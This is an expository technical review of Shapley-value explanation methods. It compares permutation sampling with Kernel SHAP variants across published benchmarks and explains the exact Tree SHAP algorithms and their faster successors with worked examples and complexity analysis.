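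The rival method also used more evaluations than necessary. It estimated each feature separately, and a marginal contribution takes two evaluations, one with the feature and one without, so one contribution for each of $d$ features takes $2d$ evaluations. Adding the features one at a time through a whole ordering, and recording the change at each step, gives $d$ marginal contributions for $d+1$ evaluations. Later orderings take only $d-1$, because the values of the empty and full coalitions are already known. With 10 features, that is 9 evaluations instead of 20, and with 100 features it is 99 instead of 200. A comparison with this approach would therefore have reduced Kernel SHAP's advantage by a factor of about two.

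### What a joint regression gains and loses

A sweep is a small Kernel SHAP regression. In the quiz game, where the true shares are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, the order A, B, C passes through the coalition of A alone and the coalition of A and B, each of which wins 5. Fitting the regression to these two coalitions, with the shares constrained to sum to 5, gives 5, 0 and 0, which are the players' marginal contributions in that order. This holds for any ordering of $d$ features, because the $d-1$ coalitions along the way and the sum constraint are just enough to determine the $d$ coefficients. Permutation sampling averages many of these small fits, whereas Kernel SHAP fits one regression to all the sampled coalitions.

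Kernel SHAP makes more use of each evaluation because it fits all the feature estimates jointly. Each coalition's value affects every estimate in the regression, since every feature is either in the coalition or out of it, whereas in a pass through a feature ordering it affects only the estimates for the feature that has just joined and the feature that joins next.

However, the two methods have different sources of noise. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) explains that the variance of an average of marginal contributions depends on the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, while the variance of a regression estimate depends on how far the fitted model is from $v(S)$. An interaction between two other features is present in both $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S)$, so it cancels in the marginal contribution of $i$,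 but in the regression it does not cancel and adds noise to the estimate for $i$.

We can compare the two effects for particular games. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s marginal contribution over random orderings, the total mean squared error of permutation sampling with $m$ evaluations is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2$$

For the regression, we use the formula from Liu and colleagues in the previous section. In the quiz game, both methods have an error of $16/m$. In the game whose value is 1 only if all three players are present, permutation sampling is slightly better, with an error of $1.33/m$ against $1.67/m$ for the regression.

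Pairing reverses this result. For permutation sampling, pairing means following each ordering with its reverse, which passes through the complements of the original ordering's coalitions. The errors in the three-player game then fall to $0.67/m$ for permutation sampling and $0.33/m$ for the regression.

The same formulas show what happens with 30 features. The table gives the regression's error divided by that of permutation sampling, for large samples drawn with the leverage probabilities (each coalition size equally often):

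| Interactions in the game | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| One group of three features | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Every pair of features, equally | 15 | Both exact |
| Every group of three, equally | 14 | 5 |

When only one group of three features interacts, paired regression needs half as many evaluations as paired orderings, regardless of the number of features. When every group of three interacts, paired regression needs five times as many, because each coalition value includes many interactions that don't involve a given feature.

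If features interact only in pairs, paired orderings are as exact as paired Kernel SHAP with the same 58 evaluations. In an ordering, the whole interaction goes to whichever feature joins second. Reversing the order gives it to the other feature, so each gets half on average.

Joint estimation is therefore not always more efficient. These games are extreme cases. A trained model may have a few strong interactions, many weak ones, or interactions of opposite sign that partly cancel, so the size of the advantage in practice has to be measured.

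### How much the version of Kernel SHAP matters

Covert and Lee compared four versions of the regression on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. They estimated each version's variance from 100 runs with 2,048 samples. Since the variance falls in proportion to the number of samples and the bias is negligible, the ratio of two variances is also the ratio of the sample sizes needed for the same error. The table gives the number of samples relative to the best version:

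| Data and model | Ordinary, paired | Ordinary | Unbiased, paired | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, boosted trees | 1 | 12.7 | 128.6 | 380.6 |
| Bank marketing, boosted trees | 1 | 7.4 | 90.6 | 176.5 |
| German credit, boosted trees | 1 | 13.7 | 422.2 | 17,437 |
| Breast cancer (100 genes), logistic regression | 1 | 2.5 | 40.4 | 90.4 |

The ordinary regression needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples without pairing as with it, about 9 times on average. The unbiased version, which uses the exact matrix $A$, needed 90 to over 17,000 times as many.

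The saving in model calls may be only half as large as the table suggests. Covert and Lee don't say whether a pair counts as one sample or two, but their pseudocode counts it as one, even though it takes two evaluations. If the table also counts a pair as one sample, the regression without pairing needed 1.2 to 6.9 times as many evaluations.

This experiment doesn't test the 2017 claim because it doesn't include permutation sampling, which Covert and Lee left to future work. But their results mean that any comparison of Kernel SHAP with permutation sampling has to specify the version of Kernel SHAP. A benchmark that used the unbiased regression, or used paired sampling for only one of the two methods, could easily give a different result.

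### Benchmarks against permutation sampling

Witter and colleagues compared the main estimators on eight datasets, with budgets from $10d$ to $640d$ evaluations, where $d$ is the number of features. For a model with 30 features, this is 300 to 19,200 evaluations, which includes the shap library's default of 2,108. They ran each estimator 10 times and measured its squared error relative to the size of the true Shapley values.

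Their main result is for their own method, RegressionMSR, which fits trees to the sampled coalitions and then corrects for the trees' errors. They report that its error can be 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. If the three factors come from the same setting, Kernel SHAP's error was about 1.7 times lower than permutation sampling's, and Leverage SHAP's about 3.2 times lower. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, permutation sampling would need about 1.7 times as many to match Kernel SHAP. But "can be" suggests favourable cases, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

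RegressionMSR's gain over Leverage SHAP comes from its use of tree models. Witter and colleagues prove that if RegressionMSR instead uses a linear model, and fits and corrects it on the same coalitions, its estimates are identical to Leverage SHAP's.

Fumagalli and colleagues published more detailed results with PolySHAP, their polynomial version of the regression, reporting errors for 14 games with 30 predictions each. The models were random forests for tabular data, three image classifiers, and a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. Their version of Kernel SHAP samples every coalition size equally often and without replacement, so it is closer to Leverage SHAP than to the 2017 algorithm.

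The table shows each other method's mean squared error divided by Kernel SHAP's, for eight of the games. The methods use pairing in every column of ratios except the first. PolySHAP includes all interactions among up to three features, but the budget was too small for this in the largest games.

| Data | $d$ | Budget | Permutation, unpaired | Permutation, paired | RegressionMSR, paired | PolySHAP, paired |
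|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 12 | 1,140 | 6.7 | 18.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Forest fires | 13 | 1,988 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Images, ResNet18 | 14 | 1,590 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Images, vision transformer | 16 | 4,156 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4,749 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | 60 | 2,900 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.8 | – |
| Health survey | 79 | 3,174 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.20 | – |
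| Crime rates | 101 | 6,188 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |

With pairing, Kernel SHAP had a lower mean error than permutation sampling in all 14 games. The ratio of permutation sampling's mean error to Kernel SHAP's was largest, at 31, for a model of house prices with 8 features, and smallest, at 1.1, for the crime data with 101 features.

The largest ratios come from games small enough to solve exactly. Eight features have only 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. The bike data has 12 features, and its budget of 1,140 evaluations covers 28% of the 4,096 coalitions. Sampling without replacement helps the regression a great deal in such cases because it comes close to using every coalition, whereas random orderings often repeat coalitions that the model has already evaluated. With 12 features, it is also practical to evaluate all 4,096 coalitions and compute the Shapley values exactly.

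The means are also heavily influenced by a few predictions that are hard to explain. For the crime data, Kernel SHAP's mean error is 0.57, but its median error is 0.19, compared with a median of 0.34 for permutation sampling. Its advantage there is a factor of 1.8 by the median, compared with 1.1 by the mean. For all five games with 30 or more features, the advantage by the median is a factor of between 1.5 and 3.3.

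### Where the ranking changes

When neither method used pairs, permutation sampling had the lower mean error in four of the 14 games: the forest-fire data, the health survey and both synthetic games with 60 features. Kernel SHAP had the lower median error in all ten games with up to 30 features, and permutation sampling had the lower median error in all four with 60 or more. This pattern fits the calculation above, in which interactions among other features add noise to the regression but cancel in marginal contributions. However, the larger games also had smaller budgets relative to the number of possible coalitions, so the benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

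Methods that model interactions among three or more features can be far more accurate than both Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling. PolySHAP reduced the error of paired Kernel SHAP by a factor of more than 10,000 on the forest-fire data, but by a factor of less than three on the image classifiers. But RegressionMSR's error was 5.8 times that of Kernel SHAP on the synthetic game that its trees fitted poorly.

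More flexible models need more coalitions before they improve the estimates. Witter and colleagues found that RegressionMSR with trees was less accurate than Kernel SHAP at small budgets but generally became more accurate than Leverage SHAP at larger ones. PolySHAP needs more coalitions than it has coefficients, whereas Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling can both produce estimates from about $d$ evaluations. However, one ordering gives only one marginal contribution per feature.

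Squared error depends mostly on the features with large errors, but many users care more about the ranking of the features. Fumagalli and colleagues also measured how well the estimates ranked all the features. By this measure, without pairing, Kernel SHAP and the other existing methods clearly outperformed PolySHAP in the games with 60 or more features, although PolySHAP identified the top five well. They suspect that PolySHAP misorders features with small attributions.

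None of these benchmarks is independent. Lundberg and Lee tested their own Kernel SHAP, Covert and Lee tested their own versions of it, and the two recent benchmarks come from the RegressionMSR and PolySHAP papers. Witter and Musco worked on both of those methods and on Leverage SHAP, whose sampling probabilities the PolySHAP benchmark uses for Kernel SHAP. The results for permutation sampling are more credible than those for the newest methods, because neither recent benchmark was designed to promote Kernel SHAP. An independent test would still be useful, especially for models with more than 30 features.

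A method that is more accurate per evaluation is not necessarily more accurate per second. Permutation sampling only averages differences, while the other methods have to fit a model to the sampled coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues found that this extra work made little difference for a vision transformer, because the model calls took most of the time. It mattered more for their random forests, where evaluating a coalition took only a single pass through the trees.

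## How does Tree SHAP compute exact values for tree ensembles?

The methods so far can explain any model, but they sample coalitions because there are usually too many to evaluate. For a collection of decision trees, *Tree SHAP* computes the Shapley values exactly, without sampling, by using the structure of the trees. Its running time depends on the size of the trees and doesn't double with every feature.

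Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the algorithm in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, and Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested it further in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Both papers use the path-dependent value function. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) also gives an algorithm for the marginal value function. This 2019 paper is the preprint of *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020).

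### Trees, ensembles and node counts

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests, each on one feature. A tree for loans might first test whether the applicant's income is above 40,000, then check debt on one branch and children on the other. The results lead to a *leaf*, which holds the tree's prediction, a number. The depth $D$ is the largest number of tests on a path from the first node (the root) to a leaf.

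Analysts usually combine hundreds or thousands of trees because a single tree is rarely accurate enough. A random forest averages its trees' predictions, while gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and then adds up all the trees' predictions.

A trained tree can also store the number of training samples that reached each node. If 1,000 samples reached a node and 300 of them went left, the left branch has a share of 0.3. The path-dependent value function uses these shares for absent features.

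### One leaf at a time

We can write a tree's prediction as a sum over its leaves. Each leaf contributes its number if the input passes every test on the path from the root, and zero otherwise. Because Shapley values are additive across games, we can calculate them for each leaf separately and then add them up over all the leaves and trees. (For a random forest, we also divide by the number of trees.)

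Each leaf depends only on the features that its path tests. The other features never change its contribution, so they get zero from it. We can also remove them from the leaf's game without changing anyone else's share, as Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove. Let $W(s,d) = s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$ be the weight in Shapley's formula for a coalition of $s$ features out of $d$. If a feature makes no difference, the coalitions with and without it have the same marginal contributions, and their weights add up to the weight in a game with one player fewer:

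$$W(s,d) + W(s+1,d) = W(s,d-1)$$

A leaf whose path tests six features therefore defines a game with six players and 64 coalitions, even if the model has 100 features. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so we need at most 4,096 combinations of a leaf and a coalition per tree, compared with $2^{100}$ coalitions in the full game.

This shortcut may be enough for shallow trees. But one of the models in the 2018 paper had trees up to 30 levels deep, and a path with 30 different features has about a billion coalitions. Tree SHAP therefore needs a second shortcut, which depends on how a leaf's contribution changes when a feature joins a coalition.

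### The value of a coalition

The straightforward way to calculate $v(S)$ is a recursion that starts at the root with a weight of 1. If a node tests a feature in $S$, the recursion follows the branch the input takes. If the feature is not in $S$, the recursion follows both branches and multiplies the weight by each branch's share of the node's training samples. At every leaf it reaches, it multiplies the leaf's value by the weight. The sum of these products is $v(S)$.

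A simplified version of an example from the 2018 paper has two features, A for fever and B for cough. The tree returns a disease risk of 80 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. It tests A first and then, if A is 1, it tests B. Half of the training samples went each way at both nodes. For a patient with both symptoms, the recursion gives:

| Features present | Weight that reaches the leaf holding 80 | Coalition value |
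|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 × 1/2 | 20 |
| A | 1 × 1/2 | 40 |
| B | 1/2 × 1 | 40 |
| A and B | 1 × 1 | 80 |

The prediction is 80 and the reference output is 20. A adds 20 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 30. The same is true of B.

The recursion visits each node at most once, and a tree with $L$ leaves has $2L-1$ nodes, so evaluating all $2^d$ coalitions in $T$ trees takes time on the order of $TL2^d$. The 2018 paper gives this figure, while the 2019 preprint gives $TLd2^d$. The extra factor of $d$ arises if we apply Shapley's formula to one feature at a time and recompute the coalition values for each.

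### Tracking coalition sizes

The faster algorithm does the work for all coalitions together. Suppose the path to a leaf tests $k$ different features, and the leaf holds the number $a$. For each feature $j$ on the path, let $r_j$ be the share of training samples that took the branch towards the leaf where the path tests $j$. Let $t_j$ be 1 if the input takes that branch too, and 0 if it doesn't. An absent feature multiplies the leaf's weight by $r_j$, and a present one multiplies it by $t_j$. The leaf therefore contributes

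$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S) = a \prod_{j \in S} t_j \prod_{j \notin S} r_j$$

to the value of coalition $S$, where both products include only features on the path. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, use an equivalent product.

When feature $i$ joins a coalition, its factor changes from $r_i$ to $t_i$ and all the other factors stay the same. Its marginal contribution is thus $a(t_i - r_i)$ times the product of the other factors, and its Shapley value for the leaf is

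$$\phi_i = a\,(t_i - r_i) \sum_{s=0}^{k-1} \frac{s!\,(k-s-1)!}{k!}\,E_s$$

where $E_s$ adds up the products of the other features' factors over all coalitions with $s$ of the other features. In the example, $r_A = r_B = 1/2$ and $t_A = t_B = 1$. To calculate A's value we need only B's factors, so $E_0 = 1/2$ and $E_1 = 1$. Both weights are 1/2, which gives

$$\phi_A = 80 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1\right) = 30$$

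The tree's other leaves hold 0, so they add nothing.

The formula replaces $2^{k-1}$ separate products with $k$ totals, one for each coalition size. As Lundberg and colleagues explain, a single total for all sizes would not be enough because Shapley's weights depend on the size of the coalition. We can calculate the totals without listing the coalitions, since $E_s$ is the coefficient of $y^s$ in the polynomial

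$$\prod_{j \neq i} (r_j + t_j\,y)$$

Multiplying out this polynomial one factor at a time takes about $k^2$ steps.

**EXTEND** adds a feature's factor as the algorithm moves down a branch. Each coalition tracked so far becomes two, one without the new feature and one with it. The coalition without it keeps its size, and its weight is multiplied by $r_j$. The coalition with it grows by one, and its weight is multiplied by $t_j$. EXTEND also keeps the Shapley weights up to date. After $k$ features, the entry for size $s$ is

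$$w_s = \frac{s!\,(k-s)!}{(k+1)!}\,E_s$$

where $E_s$ now covers all $k$ features. These are the Shapley weights for $k+1$ players, and removing one feature turns them into the weights for $k$ players that the formula for $\phi_i$ requires.

In the example, the list starts as [1]. EXTEND changes it to [1/4, 1/2] after A and to [1/12, 1/6, 1/3] after B.

**UNWIND** reverses EXTEND for one feature. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so UNWIND can remove any feature on the path, not just the most recently added one. At a leaf, the algorithm removes each feature in turn to calculate its share. Removing A from the example's list leaves [1/4, 1/2], which sums to 3/4. Multiplying by $80 \times (1 - 1/2)$ again gives 30.

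UNWIND is also needed when a path tests the same feature twice, because the feature is still only one player. Suppose half of the samples pass a test for income above 40,000, and 40% of those pass a second test for income below 60,000. At the second test, UNWIND removes the first test's factor, and EXTEND adds a combined factor with $r_j = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The new $t_j$ is 1 only if the applicant's income passes both tests.

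### From exponential to polynomial time

The list of totals has at most $D+1$ entries, so one call to EXTEND or UNWIND takes on the order of $D$ steps. Moving through all the nodes of a tree takes on the order of $LD$ steps. At each leaf, the algorithm calls UNWIND for up to $D$ features, which takes $D^2$ steps. The leaves therefore dominate the cost, and the total for $T$ trees is

$$O(TLD^2)$$

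The number of features $d$ now affects the running time only through the size of the trees and the list of results. The algorithm uses memory on the order of $D^2 + d$. If the trees are balanced, the depth $D$ is about $\log_2 L$, so the running time becomes $O(TL\log^2 L)$, as Lundberg and Lee state in the first paper on the algorithm.

For a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10, each with at most 1,024 leaves, the new formula gives about 100 million steps, compared with $1.3 \times 10^{38}$ for $TLd2^d$. Both counts leave out constant factors, which cannot make up such a large difference. Later algorithms have also reduced the $D^2$ factor.

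The same algorithm can separate interactions from individual effects. For each feature $j$, Lundberg and colleagues run it once with $j$ always present and once with $j$ always absent. Half the difference between feature $i$'s two Shapley values is its share of the interaction with $j$. In the fever and cough example, A's Shapley value is 40 when B is always present and 20 when B is always absent, so A's share of the interaction is 10. Its attribution of 30 is therefore an individual effect of 20 plus an interaction effect of 10. Repeating the calculation for every feature multiplies the running time by $d$, to $O(TdLD^2)$.

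### Why a single path is not enough

An older and much simpler method, which Ando Saabas described in 2014, follows the input from the root to its leaf and credits each tested feature with the change in the expected output at that step. In the example, the expectation rises from 20 to 40 after the test on A and to 80 after the test on B, so A gets 20 and B gets 40. These attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the expected output at the root, but they reflect only one order in which features can join, the order in which the tree tests them.

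The 2018 paper shows how this can go wrong by comparing the first tree with a second one that adds 10 to the risk whenever the patient has a cough. The second tree tests B first and then A. In simplified form, its leaves hold 0 if B is 0, 10 if only B is 1, and 90 if both are 1. The splits are again even, so the reference output is 25.

With Saabas's method, B's attribution falls from 40 to 25 even though coughing now has a larger effect. This violates consistency. Tree SHAP raises B's attribution from 30 to 35 and leaves A's at 30, as the leaves show:

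| Leaf of the second tree | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0, holds 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 1 and A = 0, holds 10 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| B = 1 and A = 1, holds 90 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

A gets a negative share from the second leaf because the patient has a fever and so cannot reach that leaf once A is present.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the increase in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as in Tree SHAP. Some people gave more credit to the first symptom that the tree tests, and fewer favoured the second, as Saabas's method does. But the two symptoms have interchangeable roles in this tree, so an equal split is the obvious answer. The result is weak evidence of how people would divide credit in a less symmetrical model.

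### The marginal version

If absent features take their values from background data, we no longer need the node counts. As with the regression, we can calculate the Shapley values for each background row separately and then average them.

With a single background row, every coalition describes a mixed applicant, who has some features from the input and the rest from the row. Each branch on the path to a leaf is one of four kinds:

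- Both the input and the row take the branch, so the feature's source makes no difference.
- Only the input takes it, so the feature has to come from the input.
- Only the row takes it, so the feature has to come from the row.
- Neither takes it, so no mixed applicant can reach the leaf.

Let $P$ be the set of features that have to come from the input, and $Q$ the set that have to come from the row. If a feature is in both sets, which can happen when the path tests it twice, no mixed applicant reaches the leaf. Otherwise, the leaf contributes its number $a$ when all of $P$ is present and all of $Q$ is absent, and zero in every other case. Laberge and Pequignot prove that the Shapley values for the leaf are

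$$\phi_i = \frac{(|P|-1)!\,|Q|!}{(|P|+|Q|)!}\,a \quad \text{for } i \in P, \qquad \phi_i = -\frac{|P|!\,(|Q|-1)!}{(|P|+|Q|)!}\,a \quad \text{for } i \in Q$$

and zero for all other features.

The fractions are probabilities over a random order in which the features join. A member of $P$ adds $a$ only if it joins after the rest of $P$ and before all of $Q$. A member of $Q$ removes $a$ only if it joins after all of $P$ and before the rest of $Q$.

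Suppose a leaf adds 12 to the loan amount and can be reached only with the applicant's income and debt and the background person's number of children. Income adds the 12 only if the features join in the order debt, income, children, which is one of six possible orders, so its share is 2. Debt's share is also 2, by the same reasoning. The number of children removes the 12 if it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders, so its share is −4. The three shares sum to zero because neither the applicant nor the background person reaches this leaf.

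In the fever and cough tree, the only leaf that matters holds 80. The patient has A = 1 and B = 1, and four possible background rows give:

| Background row | Features needed from the patient | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | A and B | 40 | 40 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | A | 80 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | B | 0 | 80 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 30 | 30 |

With these four rows, the marginal and path-dependent values happen to agree.

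The algorithm doesn't have to check every leaf. If the input and the background row take the same branch at a node, it follows only that branch. If they take different branches and the feature is already in $P$ or $Q$, it follows the input's branch for a feature in $P$ and the row's branch for a feature in $Q$. It follows both branches only when the input and the row split on a feature in neither set, adding that feature to $P$ on the input's side and to $Q$ on the row's side.

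Updating every feature in $P$ and $Q$ at each leaf would take time on the order of $Ld$ per tree. The shap library avoids this because a leaf gives the same amount to every member of $P$ and the same negative amount to every member of $Q$. It passes these two amounts back up the tree and adds them to totals at the nodes where the input and the row separated. Laberge and Pequignot explain that this reduces the time to the order of the number of nodes. For $T$ trees and $n$ background rows, the running time is therefore

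$$O(TnL)$$

The cost is proportional to the number of background rows, which the path-dependent version does not use. With 200 rows, the number used in *Explainable AI for Trees*, this formula gives twice as many steps as $TLD^2$ for trees of depth 10 and 5.6 times as many for depth 6. The actual ratio also depends on constant factors and on how many branches the algorithm can skip.

The shap library uses the marginal version of Tree SHAP by default when the user provides background data, according to Laberge and Pequignot. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) write in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the path-dependent version is more widely used because it is so efficient.

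Laberge and Pequignot wrote their proof because the 2020 paper had presented the algorithms without one. They also extend the marginal version to categorical features that span several columns. For example, an applicant's region might take up one column per region, with a 1 in the matching column and 0 in the others. The standard algorithm treats each column as a separate player, but the extended version treats all the region columns as one player, so region gets one attribution.

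### Run time, variability and other tests

Lundberg and colleagues reported that Tree SHAP explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, trained with the gradient boosting library XGBoost. At that rate, explaining 10,000 predictions takes about 13 minutes. They also timed Tree SHAP against the direct calculation on models with 50 trees, increasing the number of features and the maximum depth together. The direct calculation quickly became impractical, as expected from the factor $2^d$.

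Kernel SHAP would need more computation to estimate the values for the same model. With 100 features, the library uses 2,248 coalitions by default, so 100 background rows would require about 225,000 model calls. Each call checks up to 10 splits in each of the 1,000 trees, or up to about 2.2 billion splits in total. The marginal version of Tree SHAP visits at most about 205 million nodes for the same 100 rows, and it computes the exact values that Kernel SHAP estimates.

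*Explainable AI for Trees* compares Tree SHAP's run time and variability with those of Kernel SHAP and IME, a sampling method from Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Tree SHAP has no sampling variability, so the same model, input and background data always give the same result apart from rounding.

Kernel SHAP normally estimates marginal values, so its differences from path-dependent Tree SHAP may not come from sampling error alone. An analyst can measure that error by comparing Kernel SHAP with the marginal version of Tree SHAP on the same background rows.

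The early papers also tested whether the attributions are useful. One experiment in the 2018 paper used an XGBoost model that rated the sentiment of tweets about airlines, with 1,686 words as features. For each of 2,928 test tweets, the researchers found the feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with the one from a random training tweet. If the feature had lowered the score, the replacement should raise it. Replacing the features identified by Tree SHAP produced the largest total increase in score among the five attribution methods tested.

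Another experiment grouped people by their attributions and measured how well the groups accounted for the model's predictions. Tree SHAP did better than Saabas's method on census data, and much better on a model that predicted the cognitive scores of people in an Alzheimer's study from gene activity. Both experiments support Shapley values over simpler attributions for trees, but neither compared Tree SHAP with Kernel SHAP, so they don't show how much calculating those values exactly helps.

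### What "exact" means

Tree SHAP is exact in the sense that it returns the Shapley values of its value function without sampling error. The fever and cough tree shows how much the choice of value function can matter. Suppose a quarter of the training samples have both symptoms, a quarter have only a fever, and half have neither. The splits at both nodes are still even, so the path-dependent values don't change. If we use all the training samples as background data, the three value functions give:

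| Value function | Neither present | A present | B present | Both present | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Marginal | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Conditional | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 50 |

All three pairs of attributions are exact, and each pair adds up to 60. They differ because everyone in these data who has a cough also has a fever, so the conditional expectation given only a cough is 80. The path-dependent calculation gives 40 because it divides the weight equally at the root, even though the cough makes a fever certain.

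The 2018 paper describes the recursion as estimating the conditional expectation, and Laberge and Pequignot call the path-dependent version "Conditional TreeSHAP". But in this example, the tree's node counts are not enough to calculate the conditional values, because the tree never tests for a cough among patients without a fever. Wettenstein and colleagues note that path-dependent values can differ even between two trees that always make the same predictions.

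The leaf-by-leaf calculation also requires the model output to be a sum or an average of trees. Gradient boosting for a yes-or-no question usually adds up log odds, then converts the total into a probability. The attributions then add up to the log odds. Converting each attribution separately would not give that feature's contribution to the probability, because the conversion is not linear.

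## How have the tree algorithms been made faster?

Tree SHAP explains one prediction in a fraction of a second, but companies may want explanations for millions. In *Fast TreeSHAP*, Yang (2021) describes a random forest with 400 trees of depth 12. Explaining 20 million of its predictions can take 15 hours, even on a server with 100 processor cores.

Newer algorithms compute the same values with less work. The original path-dependent algorithm takes time on the order of $MTLD^2$ for $M$ predictions, and the newer ones reduce the $D^2$ factor. For the marginal version, newer algorithms avoid comparing every input with every background row.

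### Precomputing the totals

In the original algorithm, an absent feature $j$ multiplies a leaf's weight by the training share $r_j$. A present feature multiplies it by $t_j$, which is 0 if the input fails any of the path's tests on that feature and 1 otherwise. A coalition that contains a failed feature therefore gives the leaf no weight, so Fast TreeSHAP v1 skips it. If the input passes half the tests on a typical path, the lists of totals are half as long and the algorithm removes features from them half as often, which should cut the main part of the work to a quarter. In Yang's tests, Fast TreeSHAP v1 was only about 1.5 times faster than the original, probably because the remaining steps also take time.

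Fast TreeSHAP v2 avoids repeating the same work for different inputs. The totals for a path depend only on which of its features pass, so a path with $k$ different features has $2^k$ possible patterns. The algorithm calculates the result for every pattern in advance and stores it in a table. To explain a prediction, it looks up one number per feature at each leaf, which takes on the order of $TLD$ steps instead of $TLD^2$.

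Filling the table takes on the order of $TL2^DD$ steps, so it saves time only when there are enough predictions to explain. Yang puts the threshold at about $2^{D+1}/D$, which is 22 predictions for trees of depth 6, 205 for depth 10 and 2,341 for depth 14.

Memory is the stricter limit. A complete tree of depth $D$ has $2^D$ leaves, and the table stores $2^D$ entries for each, so every extra level quadruples its size. The table takes up 8 MB at depth 10, 2 GB at depth 14 and 32 GB at depth 16. Real trees are rarely complete at such depths, and the tables for Yang's depth-16 forests took up 0.3 to 1.8 GB.

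Yang timed the algorithms on random forests with 100 trees, explaining 10,000 predictions on a single core. Fast TreeSHAP v2 was 2.0 to 3.0 times faster than the original at depths 8 and 12, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 2.5. At depth 16 it was only about 2 times faster, because filling the tables took between 26% and 38% of the total time. A company that explains new data with the same model every week can store the tables and reuse them. Excluding the time spent filling the tables, v2 was about 3 times faster at depth 16.

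### Using a GPU

GPUTreeSHAP, which Rory Mitchell, Eibe Frank and Geoffrey Holmes published in 2022, still takes $MTLD^2$ steps but runs many of them at once. A graphics processor (GPU) runs threads in groups of 32 that all execute the same instruction. GPUTreeSHAP treats every path from the root to a leaf as a separate task and packs tasks of similar length into the same group, so few threads are idle. The packing takes time, and the algorithm doesn't handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

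How much faster GPUTreeSHAP is depends on the comparison. In benchmarks by Wettenstein and colleagues with 1,000 predictions per model, it was 1.9 to 4.9 times faster than the CPU version in XGBoost for eight models, but took at least twice as long for three very small models. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports that explaining 472,432 predictions took 0.9 seconds with GPUTreeSHAP and 151 seconds with the shap library, a factor of about 170. That test used a newer GPU and ran the library's code sequentially, and with so many predictions, fixed overhead has little effect on the total time.

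### Adding polynomials before weighting them

The totals for each coalition size are the coefficients of a polynomial with one factor, $r_j + t_j y$, for each feature on the path. The original algorithm processes this polynomial separately for every leaf and every feature. Linear TreeSHAP, by Yu and colleagues, adds the polynomials of many leaves and processes the sum once.

Leaves at different depths have polynomials of different degrees, and the Shapley weights depend on the degree. Yu and colleagues found that multiplying a polynomial by $1+y$ raises its degree without changing its weighted sum. In the fever and cough tree, removing A's factor from the polynomial of the leaf for patients with both symptoms leaves $\frac{1}{2}+y$. With weights of 1/2 and 1/2, its coefficients give 3/4. Multiplying by $1+y$ gives $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3}{2}y+y^2$, and the weights for one more player, 1/3, 1/6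 and 1/3, again give 3/4. The sum stays the same because the extra factor corresponds to a player who never adds anything, and such a player doesn't change anyone else's share.

The algorithm can therefore raise all the polynomials below a branch to the same degree and add them. It then removes the factor of the feature that the branch tests, which those leaves have in common, and applies the weights. (If the path tests the feature again further down, a correction cancels the earlier result.) A tree has about $2L$ branches, and each takes on the order of $D$ steps, so the running time is

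$$O(MTLD)$$

Linear TreeSHAP doesn't need a table that grows exponentially with depth, and its memory use is on the order of $D^2+d$, as in the original algorithm. Yu and colleagues compared the algorithms on trees with depths from 2 to 18, using two datasets and a single core. Linear TreeSHAP was the fastest in every case. At depth 18 on one dataset, Fast TreeSHAP v2 needed so much memory that it fell back to v1.

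Linear TreeSHAP keeps each operation within $D$ steps by storing a polynomial as its values at $D+1$ points instead of its coefficients. It can then add, multiply and divide polynomials by doing the same to their values. But Shapley's weights apply to coefficients, so the algorithm converts the weights with the inverse of a *Vandermonde matrix*, which contains the powers of the points. At most points $y$ between −1 and 1, high powers such as $y^{18}$ and $y^{20}$ are nearly equal. The inverse must therefore have very large entries of opposite sign to separate these powers, and such entries magnify rounding errors.

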